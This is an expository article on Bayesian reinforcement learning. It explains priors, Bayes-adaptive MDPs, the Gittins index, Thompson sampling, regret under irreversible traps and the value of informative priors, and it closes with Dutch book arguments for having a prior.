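# Bayesian Reinforcement Learning and What Is Lost Without a Prior

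## The Bayesian model of a learning agent

A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly takes an action, observes the result and receives a numerical reward, aiming to collect as much reward as possible over time. In Bayesian reinforcement learning, the agent does not know how its environment works and represents that ignorance by a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. Its designer chooses the initial distribution, called the prior, before the agent has seen any data. The agent updates the distribution by Bayes' rule as it gathers data, and it picks actions by the reward it expects under the updated distribution.

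*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) names two main attractions of the approach. Designers can encode what they already know in the prior, and the agent can use its probabilities to decide in a principled way when to try something unfamiliar and when to stick with what has worked. The prior is also the main weakness, because somebody has to choose it and an agent with a poor one can behave badly for a long time.

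### Environments and policies

An agent's history is the record of its past actions and observations. An environment, in the broadest sense, is anything that maps each history to a probability distribution over the agent's next observation. A policy maps each history to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions.

Most of the theory uses a narrower kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, which give the chance of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

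Researchers have often tested algorithms on a small MDP called the Chain problem, which Strens introduced in 2000. It has five states in a row. Action 1 moves the agent one state to the right with probability 0.8 and returns it to the start with probability 0.2, while action 2 reverses these probabilities. Each return to the start gives a reward of 2, and the far end of the chain gives a reward of 10 per step until the agent returns to the start. The best policy is always to take action 1, but an agent that does not know the probabilities and rewards may settle for the small, frequent rewards of action 2.

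Over an endless run the total reward can be infinite, so the usual objective is the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of the same reward now. The most that an agent can expect to earn from state $s$ is the optimal value $V^*(s)$, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

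$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

The value of a state is thus the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. If the transition probabilities and rewards are known, a computer can solve the equation by starting from a guess for $V^*$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge.

### The prior over environments

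Now suppose that the agent does not know the transition probabilities. The hypothesis class is the set of environments it considers possible, and the prior $w$ gives each environment $\nu$ in that class a weight $w(\nu)$. After a history $h$, Bayes' rule yields the posterior

$$w(\nu|h) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(h)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,\nu'(h)}$$

where $\nu(h)$ is the probability that $\nu$ gives to the observations in $h$, taking the agent's actions as fixed. Environments that predicted the data well gain weight at the expense of the others. An environment that starts with weight zero keeps it whatever happens.

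For an MDP with finitely many states, the usual prior is the Dirichlet distribution. Each state-action pair is like a loaded die whose faces are the possible next states, and the Dirichlet distribution describes beliefs about the loading with one positive number per face, which acts as a count of imaginary earlier rolls. When the agent sees a transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, it adds one to the count $\phi_{s,a,s'}$, and its predicted probability for any next state is that state's count divided by the total for the pair. Suppose an agent in the Chain problem knows that action 1 can only advance or reset, starts with a count of one for each, and sees seven advances and three resets. It then predicts an advance with probability 8/12. Silver (1963), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, had already used this distribution, under the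 name "multidimensional Beta", as a prior over the rows of an unknown transition matrix. The distribution is convenient because a table of counts holds everything in the history that affects the agent's beliefs.

In the standard model, the agent knows from the outset which states and actions exist, and it always observes its current state. It does not know the transition probabilities, but these do not change over time. In most treatments the agent also knows the reward function. Extensions relax each of these assumptions, and Silver studied random rewards as early as 1963. Uncertainty about rewards adds a difficulty, because an agent may never observe the data that would correct a wrong belief about them.

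A prior alone does not tell the agent what to do. It also needs a criterion for comparing policies, because a policy that does well in one environment may do badly in another. van Hee (1978), in a monograph on controlling Markov chains with unknown transition laws, observed that only in trivial situations does one policy earn the most discounted reward in every possible environment. The Bayesian answer is to average. Writing $V^\pi_\nu$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, a Bayes-optimal policy is one that maximizes

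$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V^\pi_\nu$$

Van Hee pointed out that a decision-maker can read the weights in this sum either as beliefs or as a statement of how much each possible environment matters. The monograph also notes that averaging is unnecessary when only the long-run average reward counts and the agent is sure to keep getting the information it needs. Some policies then do at least as well as every other policy in every environment, so the agent can choose one without a prior. This exception does not hold under discounting, because the rewards the agent loses while learning permanently lower its total.

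### The belief as part of the state

Finding the policy with the highest average over many environments reduces to solving a single MDP with an enlarged state. Each state is a pair $(s,\phi)$, where $s$ is the physical state and $\phi$ is the full table of counts. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call this pair a hyper-state. When the agent takes action $a$ in $(s,\phi)$, the physical state moves to $s'$ with the agent's predicted probability, which it can compute from the counts. The count for that transition then increases by one with certainty. Neither step involves an unknown quantity. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) describes the transition dynamics of the new process as "fully known", even though those of the original one are not.

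This enlarged process is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, and its Bellman equation is

$$V^*(s,\phi) = \max_{a}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \frac{\phi_{s,a,s'}}{\sum_{s''}\phi_{s,a,s''}}\,V^*(s',\phi')\Big]$$

where $\phi'$ is the table after the update. The term that matters is $V^*(s',\phi')$. The value of the agent's next position depends on what the agent will know when it gets there, so an action that is likely to teach it something useful scores higher for that reason, and by exactly the extra reward that the knowledge can bring.

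The idea is almost as old as dynamic programming. Richard Bellman applied it to the design of experiments in 1956, and Bellman and Kalaba set out the general form in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes* (1959). They combined the physical state with an "information pattern", a probability distribution over whatever the controller did not know. In their example, a random push disturbs a system at each step with an unknown probability $p$, and the information pattern reduces to the number of steps with a push and the number without. They remarked that such work put them in "the ironical position of making precise what we mean by ignorance". They also treated Bayesian updating as an assumption, noting in a footnote that it was reasonable but "not the only one possible".

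Martin's book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains*, which began as a doctoral thesis at MIT, followed in 1967. According to van Hee, Hinderer gave the first systematic proof in 1970 that, for countable sets of states and actions, the enlarged problem is equivalent to the original one. Current papers usually credit the Bayes-adaptive MDP to Duff's dissertation, *Optimal learning* (2002).

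### An example with two pulls

The smallest interesting case is a bandit problem, an MDP with a single state in which each action pulls one arm of a slot machine. In this example, the agent has two pulls and does not discount the second reward. One arm always pays 0.55. The other pays 1 with an unknown probability $p$ and otherwise pays nothing, and the agent's prior over $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1. This prior is a two-outcome Dirichlet distribution with a count of one for "pays" and one for "does not pay", so the agent expects the unknown arm to pay 0.5 on the first pull.

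An agent that looked only one pull ahead would take the known arm, since 0.55 is more than 0.5. It would learn nothing from that pull, so it would choose the same arm again and finish with a total of 1.10.

The Bayes-adaptive calculation starts from the last pull and works backwards. Suppose that the agent has tried the unknown arm once. If the arm paid, the counts are two and one, the predicted probability is 2/3, and the agent should pull it again. If it did not pay, the prediction falls to 1/3 and the agent should switch to the known arm for 0.55. Before the first pull the agent gives each outcome a probability of one half, so trying the unknown arm first is worth

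$$0.5 + 0.5\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right) + 0.5\,(0.55) = 1.108$$

This is more than 1.10, so the Bayes-optimal policy starts with the arm that looks worse. The agent gives up 0.05 on the first pull and gains about 0.058 on the second, because half the time the first pull reveals an option better than 0.55.

In this calculation, exploration follows from the prior and the number of pulls left, without a separate bonus for trying unfamiliar arms. Many algorithms that lack a prior have to add such a bonus by hand. The UCB rule adds $\sqrt{2\ln t / t_a}$ to the average payment of an arm that the agent has pulled $t_a$ times in $t$ steps, which favors arms it has rarely pulled. In the Bayesian calculation with two pulls, the unknown arm is worth trying as long as the known one pays less than 5/9, or about 0.556. With three pulls, that threshold rises to 0.591. A different prior can remove the incentive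 to explore. If the agent started with ten counts for each outcome, it would still expect 0.5 from the unknown arm, but a single success would raise its estimate only to 11/21, or 0.524. No result of the first pull could then change the second, so the agent would never try the arm.

### Why agents have to approximate

Working backwards was easy with two pulls and three relevant tables of counts. In a larger problem, each step can add to any of $|S|$ counts, and Ghavamzadeh and colleagues put the number of reachable hyper-states after $t$ steps at $|S|^t$. With ten states and twenty steps, that is $10^{20}$. Van Hee reports that Martin, one of the early researchers, found examples with only two states and two actions very time-consuming. Four decades later, computers were much faster, but Ross and Pineau (2012) noted in *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains*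 that most methods still handled only 10 to 20 states. *VariBASed* (2026) describes the exact problem as intractable for most interesting cases. When the environment is too complicated for a table of counts, even keeping track of the belief is usually intractable.

Bandits are the main exception. Gittins proved in 1979 that, with discounting, the agent can act optimally by computing an index for each arm separately and always pulling the arm with the highest index. This avoids a search over all combinations of beliefs. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, tried to extend this advantage to general MDPs by modelling them locally as bandits.

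Another approach is to search only the futures that seem likely. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) do this in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*. Their planner draws one MDP from the posterior, simulates an episode in it, and records the reward in a tree of possible histories. It repeats this up to thousands of times before each real action. They proved that the values at the root of the tree approach the Bayes-optimal values as the number of simulations grows. On a standard maze task, the planner scored 965 on average, against 818 for the best earlier method they compared.

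Shortcuts that reduce computation can lose what made the Bayesian solution attractive. One, which *EUBRL* (2025) describes as simple yet effective, is to plan in the "mean MDP", where the agent uses its current predictions and ignores that its belief will change. In the two-pull example, this agent takes the known arm twice. It needs a separate incentive to explore, such as a bonus. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (2023) reports that the approximations in earlier model-free methods, which learn values or policies without modelling the environment's dynamics, can similarly lead to policies arbitrarily far from Bayes-optimal.

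The most common approximation is Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling, which Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts as if it were the true one, updates the posterior and draws again. The agent therefore chooses each action with the posterior probability that it is the best one. In an MDP, the agent finds an optimal policy for the sampled model and follows it for an episode or a fixed number of steps before drawing another model.

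Thompson sampling explores because its draws vary, and it doesn't account for whether enough pulls remain to use what it learns. In the two-pull example it starts with the unknown arm 45% of the time, and it sometimes tries that arm for the first time on the last pull, when the information can no longer be used. Its expected total is 1.074, less than the agent would get by ignoring the unknown arm. It does much better in long runs, and some guarantees hold for runs of any length. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues cite a proof by Guha and Munagala that, with two arms, it pulls the wrong one at most twice as often on average as the best possible policy.

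### Regret and realizability

Regret measures what the agent lost by not knowing its environment. It is the reward that a stated benchmark would have earned minus the reward that the agent earned. The usual benchmark is the best policy for the true environment. If $V^\pi_{\nu,T}$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ over $T$ steps in environment $\nu$, and $V^*_{\nu,T}$ is the highest value that any policy can reach there, then the expected regret is

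$$\text{Reg}_T(\pi,\nu) = V^*_{\nu,T} - V^\pi_{\nu,T}$$

Even a Bayes-optimal agent has regret, because the benchmark it is compared with never has to explore. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver on a track of unknown slipperiness, who has to brake a few times to learn how the car responds and so loses time on the first lap. This regret comes from not knowing the environment, not from a mistake. It can grow very large if the environment contains traps, low-reward situations that the agent can enter but not leave.

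The formula gives a number for each environment, and there are two standard ways to combine these numbers into one score for a policy. Bayesian regret is their average under the prior, $\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\text{Reg}_T(\pi,\nu)$. Worst-case regret is the largest of them over a class of environments, $\sup_\nu \text{Reg}_T(\pi,\nu)$, and involves no prior. Either score can be used whether or not the agent itself uses a prior. For example, a Thompson sampler uses a prior to act, but a theorist can still bound its worst-case regret. A bound on worst-case regret also bounds Bayesian regret under every prior on the same class, because an average cannot exceed the maximum.

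The Bayes-optimal policy always has the lowest Bayesian regret, because the benchmark's average reward does not depend on what the agent does. It does not always have the lowest worst-case regret, as four policies for the two-pull problem illustrate. The fourth policy randomly picks one of the first two to follow before the first pull.

| Policy | Expected reward | Bayesian regret | Worst-case regret |
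|---|---|---|---|
| Known arm twice | 1.100 | 0.203 | 0.900 (at $p=1$) |
| Unknown arm first, then the better-looking arm (Bayes-optimal) | 1.108 | 0.194 | 0.550 (at $p=0$) |
| Thompson sampling | 1.074 | 0.229 | 0.445 (at $p=1$) |
| Bayes-optimal policy with probability 0.62, otherwise known arm twice | 1.105 | 0.197 | 0.341 (at $p=0$ and $p=1$) |

Thompson sampling ranks last on Bayesian regret and second on worst-case regret. The randomized policy earns about 0.003 less expected reward but lowers worst-case regret from 0.550 to 0.341. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much one trusts the uniform prior.

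Many guarantees for Bayesian agents also assume that the problem is realizable, meaning that the true environment is in the hypothesis class and has positive prior weight. Some authors call this a "grain of truth". Under a continuous prior, such as the uniform prior over $p$, no single value has positive probability, so the requirement is that every neighbourhood of the true value has positive probability. The two-pull problem is realizable if the unknown arm pays with some fixed probability. If the machine instead paid on every second pull, no value of $p$ would describe it, and with more data the agent's beliefs would converge to $p = 0.5$, the best approximation in its class.

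A prior is misspecified if it gives the true environment too little weight or none. An agent that starts with a thousand counts against a good arm gives the true environment too little weight. Enough pulls of that arm would correct the error, but the agent may never choose to make them. The agent facing the alternating machine gives the true environment no weight, so no number of pulls can correct its error.

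## What the prior does for the agent

A prior lets an agent work out how much a piece of information is worth, decide whether to take a step it cannot reverse, and find a good policy with less data. These benefits are easy to confuse because the Bayes-adaptive calculation provides all three at once, but an agent without a prior loses some of them much more than others.

### The price of information

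In the two-pull problem, the unknown arm was worth trying as long as the known arm yielded less than 5/9 per pull. This threshold is the largest guaranteed reward per pull that the agent should give up to try the unknown arm. The Gittins index extends the same idea to an endless series of pulls with discounted rewards.

Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, introduce the index with a box problem devised by the economist Weitzman. An agent pays to open each closed box it chooses, and at the end it keeps the contents of one open box. In their example, one box is already open and holds 10, and opening each of two others costs 1. Box A holds 14 with probability 1/2 and is otherwise empty. Box B holds 18 with probability 1/5 and is otherwise empty. If the agent could open only one more box, it should choose A, which gives an expected value, net of costs, of 11 against 10.6 for B.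 Since it may open both, it should start with B, which gives 11.4 against 11.3 for starting with A.

The agent can find the right order without comparing whole plans by computing an index for each closed box. The index is the amount $g$ already in hand at which opening the box would break even. For A, $\tfrac12(14-g)=1$, so $g=12$. For B, $\tfrac15(18-g)=1$, so $g=13$. The agent keeps opening the closed box with the highest index until an open box holds more than the index of every closed one.

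For a bandit arm, the sure alternative is a fixed payment per pull, to which the agent can switch permanently at any time. The index is the fixed payment at which switching now and pulling the arm at least once more are equally good. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) calls it the "threshold price" still worth paying for the possibility of further play. If $\phi$ is the arm's table of counts, $r_i$ its payment on pull $i$ and $\gamma$ the discount factor, then

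$$G(\phi)=\sup_{\tau\ge 1}\frac{\mathbb{E}_\phi\big[\sum_{i=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^i r_i\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\phi\big[\sum_{i=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^i\big]}$$

Here $\tau$ is a rule for when to stop pulling, which can depend on the arm's rewards so far. The index is the highest average reward per discounted pull that any stopping rule can achieve. The same formula gives the two-pull threshold. Without discounting, the rule "pull again only if the first pull gave a reward" earns an expected $0.5+0.5\times\tfrac23=0.833$ over an expected 1.5 pulls, which is 5/9 per pull.

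*Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) lists approximate values of the index for a discount factor of 0.99. In the table below, the counts include the imaginary pulls that make up the prior, and the value of learning is the index minus the expected payment.

| Successes, failures | Expected payment | Gittins index | Value of learning |
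|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (uniform prior) | 0.500 | 0.870 | 0.370 |
| 1, 2 | 0.333 | 0.701 | 0.367 |
| 1, 3 | 0.250 | 0.567 | 0.317 |
| 1, 4 | 0.200 | 0.470 | 0.270 |
| 4, 4 | 0.500 | 0.695 | 0.195 |
| 6, 6 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.150 |

Suppose two agents, both calculating correctly, face the same choice between an unknown arm and an arm known to pay 0.55. The agent with a uniform prior tries the unknown arm and gives up after three failures in a row. The other agent, whose prior already contains one success and four failures, never tries it.

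The agent cannot compute the index without a prior, because both expectations in the formula are over payments the arm has not yet made, and the agent needs a probability for each of them. Those probabilities come entirely from the prior before the first pull and mostly from data after many pulls. If the agent knows only that $p$ lies between 0 and 1, the index could lie anywhere in that range too. Rules such as UCB score each arm separately without a prior, and *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) traces some index rules back to approximations of the Gittins index that theorists later studied without the Bayesian model. But theorists choose the bonus in such rules to make a regret bound hold, and the bonus does not measure how much extra reward the information will bring.

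For decades researchers thought the bandit problem was hopeless. Scully and Terenin repeat the statistician Peter Whittle's story of an eminent colleague who was told that somebody had solved it and replied that it was "not of such a nature" that it could be solved. In 1974 Gittins and Jones published the solution, a theorem that always pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal. By the formulas in Villar and colleagues, working backwards through all combinations of beliefs takes about 1.1 billion evaluations for three arms and a cutoff of 100 pulls. Computing the index takes 4,851, and the same table then works for any number of arms.

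The theorem holds only if the arms are independent, an arm doesn't change while the agent pulls another, and the agent keeps pulling forever with discounted rewards. It fails when the number of pulls is fixed, because each pull leaves less time to exploit every arm. Villar and colleagues use a modified index that accounts for the number of pulls remaining. For an arm with a uniform prior and no discounting, the index is 0.856 with 80 pulls left, 0.811 with 40 and 0.5 with one. Pulling the arm with the highest modified index is usually close to optimal, but no theorem guarantees it. In a general MDP, an action also changes the agent's state and therefore what it can try next, so the agent usually cannot compute a separate index for each action and has to solve the whole Bayes-adaptive MDP.

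Villar and colleagues also simulated a clinical trial with 148 patients and two treatments, with success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5. Each method started from uniform priors. The Gittins index produced 70.2 successes on average, and the modified index 70.7. Always choosing the treatment with the higher expected success rate, ignoring the value of learning, gave 67.8. A version of UCB gave 66.0, a tuned form of Thompson sampling 64.9, and assigning patients to the treatments with equal probability 59.2. Giving every patient the better treatment would have produced 74.

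These figures are for a single pair of success rates, not an average over the prior, so they illustrate the theorem but do not test it. Under the Gittins index only about 19 patients received the worse treatment, but the chance that the trial would detect a significant difference fell from 81% under equal randomization to 36%. The index counts information only through the successes it brings within the agent's own discounted run, so a designer who also cares about future patients has to include them in the reward.

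### Choices that the agent cannot reverse

An agent that wastes a pull on a bad arm can return to a better one, but in some environments a mistake cannot be undone. Suppose an agent is in a room that gives a reward of 0.5 per step and has one door, which the agent has never opened. In the good world, the door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step, and in the bad world it leads to a trap, a room that gives no reward. The agent cannot come back from either room, and nothing it observes before opening the door depends on which world it is in.

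A prior makes the choice easy. If the agent assigns probability $q$ to the bad world, going through the door earns an expected $1-q$ per step and staying earns 0.5. Waiting brings no evidence, so a Bayes-optimal agent enters at once if $q<0.5$. This holds however patient the agent is, because both options have a constant expected reward per step.

Now take the prior away. The agent runs for $T$ steps and goes through the door after $t$ of them, where $t=T$ means that it never does. In the good world, the best policy enters immediately and earns $T$. The agent earns $0.5t+(T-t)$, so its regret is $0.5t$. In the bad world, the best policy stays and earns $0.5T$. The agent earns $0.5t$, so its regret is $0.5(T-t)$. The sum does not depend on $t$:

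$$0.5t+0.5(T-t)=0.5T$$

At least one of the two regrets must therefore be $0.25T$ or more. Choosing $t$ at random does not lower this bound. The agent sees the same things in both worlds until it enters, so $t$ has the same distribution in both, and the expected regrets still add up to $0.5T$. The lowest worst-case expected regret is exactly $0.25T$, or 250 over 1,000 steps, which the agent achieves by entering halfway through or by tossing a fair coin at the start.

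If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the agent's average loss per step never shrinks. Theorists usually say that an agent learns a class of environments only if its regret in each of them grows more slowly than $T$, or "sublinearly". *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state from which sublinear regret is impossible, and uses a similar pair of environments to show that every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls its version the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk it.

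The hypothesis class in the door example contains just two environments, and the agent knows everything about both. The agent lacks only the number $q$, so more computing power or a better learning algorithm would not help.

Having that number settles the choice, but it does not make the problem learnable. A Bayes-optimal agent loses $0.5T$ whenever it has bet on the wrong world, so its Bayesian regret is

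$$0.5\,T\,\min(q,\,1-q)$$

At $q=0.1$ this is $0.05T$, small but still proportional to $T$. At $q=0.5$, the least favourable prior, it is $0.25T$, the same as the best worst-case regret. The prior determines in which world the agent accepts a large loss. If the agent is confident and wrong, it loses the full $0.5T$.

The same formula gives the value of information. Suppose the door has a window, and the agent can give up some reward to look through it before deciding. After looking, the agent enters only in the good world, so it expects to earn $(1-q)+0.5q$ per step. Without looking, it expects the larger of $1-q$ and 0.5. The difference is $0.5\min(q,1-q)$ per step, which is the Bayesian regret that looking would remove. With $q=0.1$ and 1,000 steps, the agent should give up at most 50 units of reward to look. Without $q$, it can only determine that looking is worth between 0 and 250.

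Most regret guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that mistakes are recoverable. Plaut and colleagues list the common ways of doing this. Some theorists regularly return the agent to its starting state, and others assume that it can get from any state to any other. Still others compare the agent only with the best it could do from the states it has actually reached. By that last standard, an agent in the zero-reward room is performing optimally, because no policy could do better from there. Kosoy points out that algorithms with guarantees over sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they include a phase of random exploration.

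If mistakes can be permanent, the agent needs to know something in advance or be able to ask a mentor. Kosoy concludes that prior knowledge is unavoidable. This knowledge can take forms other than a probability distribution. Some of the work that Plaut and colleagues survey gives the agent a list of catastrophic actions, and other work gives it a policy known to be safe. In the door example, a rule against opening unfamiliar doors would prevent the worst outcome, but the agent would lose $0.5T$ in the good world. Whether the rule is good still depends on how likely that world is.

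### How much data a prior saves

When mistakes are recoverable, an agent that starts with no assumptions about the arms can still find the best one, but a good prior lets it do so sooner. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give the example of an online shop that learns which products to suggest. A customer who has put one product in the cart probably likes other products of the same brand, and a shop that assumes this from the start does not have to learn it through failed suggestions. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues add that a prior stops a few unusual early results from pulling the agent's estimates far from the truth.

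In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2014) quantify the benefit of a prior. They distinguish "hard knowledge", which is what the hypothesis class rules out, from "soft knowledge", which is how likely the remaining hypotheses are. Almost all earlier regret bounds depended only on hard knowledge, so they could not show how much an agent gains from knowing that some arms are more promising than others.

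Their measure of what the agent does not know is the entropy of the best arm. If $A^*$ is the best arm and the prior gives each arm $a$ a probability of being it, then

$$H(A^*)=-\sum_a P(A^*=a)\,\ln P(A^*=a)$$

The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If eight arms are equally likely to be best, the entropy is $\ln 8$, or 2.08 nats. If the prior gives one arm a 90% chance and divides the rest equally among the other seven, the entropy is 0.52 nats.

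The second ingredient is the information ratio, which compares what a step costs with what the agent learns from it:

$$\Gamma_t=\frac{(\text{expected regret in step }t)^2}{\text{expected reduction in the entropy of }A^*\text{ in step }t}$$

*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this roughly as the cost per bit of information about the best action. Suppose that the ratio never exceeds some number $\bar\Gamma$, and write $I_t$ for the expected entropy reduction in step $t$. The regret in that step is then at most $\sqrt{\bar\Gamma I_t}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total over $T$ steps is at most $\sqrt{\bar\Gamma\,T\sum_t I_t}$. The agent cannot learn more about the best arm than it was missing at the start, so the expected sum of the $I_t$ is at most $H(A^*)$. Russo and Van Roy also prove that for Thompson sampling with $K$ arms, and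 rewards that vary by at most 1, the ratio never exceeds $K/2$. Together these give

$$\text{Bayesian regret}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,K\,H(A^*)\,T}$$

For eight arms and 1,000 pulls, the bound is 91 under the even prior and 46 under the confident one. The bound approaches zero as the entropy does. If the agent also knows how the arms are related, it learns about many of them from a single pull, and the information ratio falls. For example, when expected reward is a linear function of $d$ known features, $d$ replaces $K$ in the bound. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) refines the argument for problems with very many actions.

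The bound averages over the prior, so it does not protect an agent whose prior is confidently wrong. An informative prior also lowers the bound by only a constant factor. Regret still grows with $\sqrt{T}$, and an agent can achieve nearly that rate without an informative prior. Russo and Van Roy cite a result of Agrawal and Goyal that, when each arm gives a reward of 0 or 1, Thompson sampling with a uniform prior has regret of order at most $\sqrt{K\,T\ln T}$, whatever the true probabilities are. An agent without good prior knowledge therefore learns more slowly in a bandit problem, but in the door example it has no guarantee of learning at all.

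An upper bound alone cannot show that an agent with less prior knowledge really must lose more, and Russo and Van Roy knew of no general lower bound that depended on the prior. Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026), in *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, use bounds from both sides to work out what a scientific model is worth as a source of prior knowledge. In their setting, the agent chooses repeatedly among $K$ policies. Before it starts, a model of the system, such as a set of equations for how the body clears a drug, recommends one of them. They define the model's mechanistic information $R_{\text{mech}}$ as the mutual information between the recommended policy and the truly best one. This is the average number of nats by which the recommendation reduces the entropy of the best policy. What remains is the residual entropy:

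$$H_{\text{mech}}=H(\pi^*)-R_{\text{mech}}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. A model that always recommends the best policy leaves a residual entropy of zero. A model whose recommendations are unrelated to the best policy leaves the entropy unchanged. Predictive accuracy matters only insofar as it affects the choice. If a model overstates the reward of every policy by the same amount, its recommendation is still correct. If it is accurate almost everywhere but ranks the top two policies in the wrong order, its recommendation is wrong.

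If Thompson sampling starts from the prior updated on the recommendation, Russo and Van Roy's bound implies that its Bayesian regret over $N$ rounds is at most $C\sqrt{K N H_{\text{mech}}}$ for some constant $C$. For every algorithm, there is also a prior under which the regret is at least $c\sqrt{K N H_{\text{mech}}/\ln K}$, if $N is large enough and the algorithm has not yet settled on the best policy. These bounds match up to constants and a factor of $\sqrt{\ln K}$. To the same precision, the model reduces the number of rounds the agent needs to reach a given average regret by a factor of $H(\pi^*)/H_{\text{mech}}$.

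Shufaro and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of chemotherapy with 5-fluorouracil, a standard drug for colorectal cancer. Doctors usually set the dose by body surface area, but only about a fifth of patients reach the intended exposure with this method. In the simulation, the agent chose among eight dose levels and received a reward of 1 if the patient's exposure fell within the target range, and 0 otherwise. Every patient received the standard dose in the first treatment cycle and gave one blood sample, which a simplified model of drug clearance used to recommend a dose. The agent's prior came from a separate simulated study of 2,000 patients, which recorded how often each dose was actually best for patients with a given recommendation. The agent then used Thompson sampling to choose doses for 11 more cycles. The test used 10,000 new patients from the same simulated population.

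| Policy | Regret over 11 cycles | Relative to the model-based prior |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling with the model-based prior | 1.66 | 1.00 |
| Recommended dose in every cycle, no learning | 1.83 | 1.11 |
| Standard dose in every cycle | 2.97 | 1.79 |
| Thompson sampling with a uniform prior | 3.07 | 1.85 |

The uninformed learner did slightly worse than standard dosing, because 11 cycles are too few to try eight doses. Most of the improvement came from the blood sample and the clearance model. An agent that followed the recommendation and learned nothing afterwards had a regret of 1.83, and learning from the rewards lowered it by only about a tenth.

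The result is less clear as a test of the theory. The recommendation carried 0.42 of the 2.03 nats needed to identify the best dose, so the square-root formula predicts that regret should fall by a factor of about 1.12. The measured factor was 1.85. Part of the gap probably arose because, besides the recommendation, the simulated study gave the better-informed agent information about how patients with each optimal dose respond to the other doses. That agent could therefore learn about several doses from one failure, while the uninformed learner treated the eight doses as unrelated. When the researchers made the blood test much noisier, the recommendation carried only 0.18 nats, yet the uninformed learner still had 1.54 times the regret.

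The advantage also depends on building the prior from the truly best dose for each patient in the earlier study. A simulator can supply this, but a real study records each patient's response only to the doses given. The simulation also treats overdosing and underdosing as equally bad, although overdosing causes most of the severe side effects, and it assumes that a patient's response to a given dose does not change systematically from cycle to cycle. Shufaro and colleagues tested a biased clearance model by calibrating it only on patients who clear the drug unusually slowly or quickly. Regret rose to at most 1.83, still well below that of both standard dosing and the uninformed learner. However, they refitted the prior on the same biased group, using the true best doses, so the agent could learn how far to trust the biased recommendations.

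## Arguments that a rational agent must have a prior

Three well-known arguments are meant to show that a rational agent must have a prior. Each starts from a modest requirement: the agent should not accept a sure loss, should not follow a policy when another does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, or should keep its preferences consistent. The conclusion in each case is that an agent meeting the requirement behaves as if it had a prior. None of the arguments determines which prior that is, or whether it fits the world.

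### Bets that lose for certain

In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently treated a degree of belief as a price. Suppose a ticket pays 1 dollar if some event happens. An agent believes in the event to degree $p$ if it would either buy or sell the ticket for $p$ dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of an agent that believes both a statement and its denial to degree 0.51. The agent would pay 1.02 dollars for two tickets that together always pay 1 dollar. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book.

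Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, sets out the argument in four premises:

1. An agent's degrees of belief match its betting prices.
2. If those prices break the laws of probability, there is a Dutch book at those prices.
3. If there is such a book, a bookmaker can inflict a sure loss on the agent.
4. An agent open to such a loss is irrational.

The second premise is a theorem. Suppose two events cannot both happen, and the agent prices tickets on them at 0.3 and 0.2 but a ticket on "one or the other" at 0.6. A bookmaker sells the agent the combined ticket for 0.6 and buys the two single tickets from it for 0.5. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the agent loses 0.1. Kemeny and Lehman separately proved the converse in 1955, that prices that obey the laws of probability never allow a Dutch book. Hájek points out that the argument needs this result too, because there would be little reason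 to obey the laws if agents that obeyed them also faced sure losses.

An agent could avoid the loss by refusing to bet, and it may have no reason to expect a bookmaker. Defenders reply that the bookmaker only illustrates a flaw in the agent's valuations. The agent in the first example values a sure dollar at $1.02 when it comes as two tickets. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* presents the argument as a drama and argues that it is more valuable than most of its critics think.

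This reply still assumes that the agent will buy and sell each ticket at the same price, and that it values several tickets together at the sum of their separate prices. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, calls the readiness to take either side of any bet a "very strong assumption" and wonders whether any financier has ever felt bound by it. If an agent will pay at most 20 cents for a ticket and sell it for no less than 40, its behaviour reveals a range of probabilities rather than a single one.

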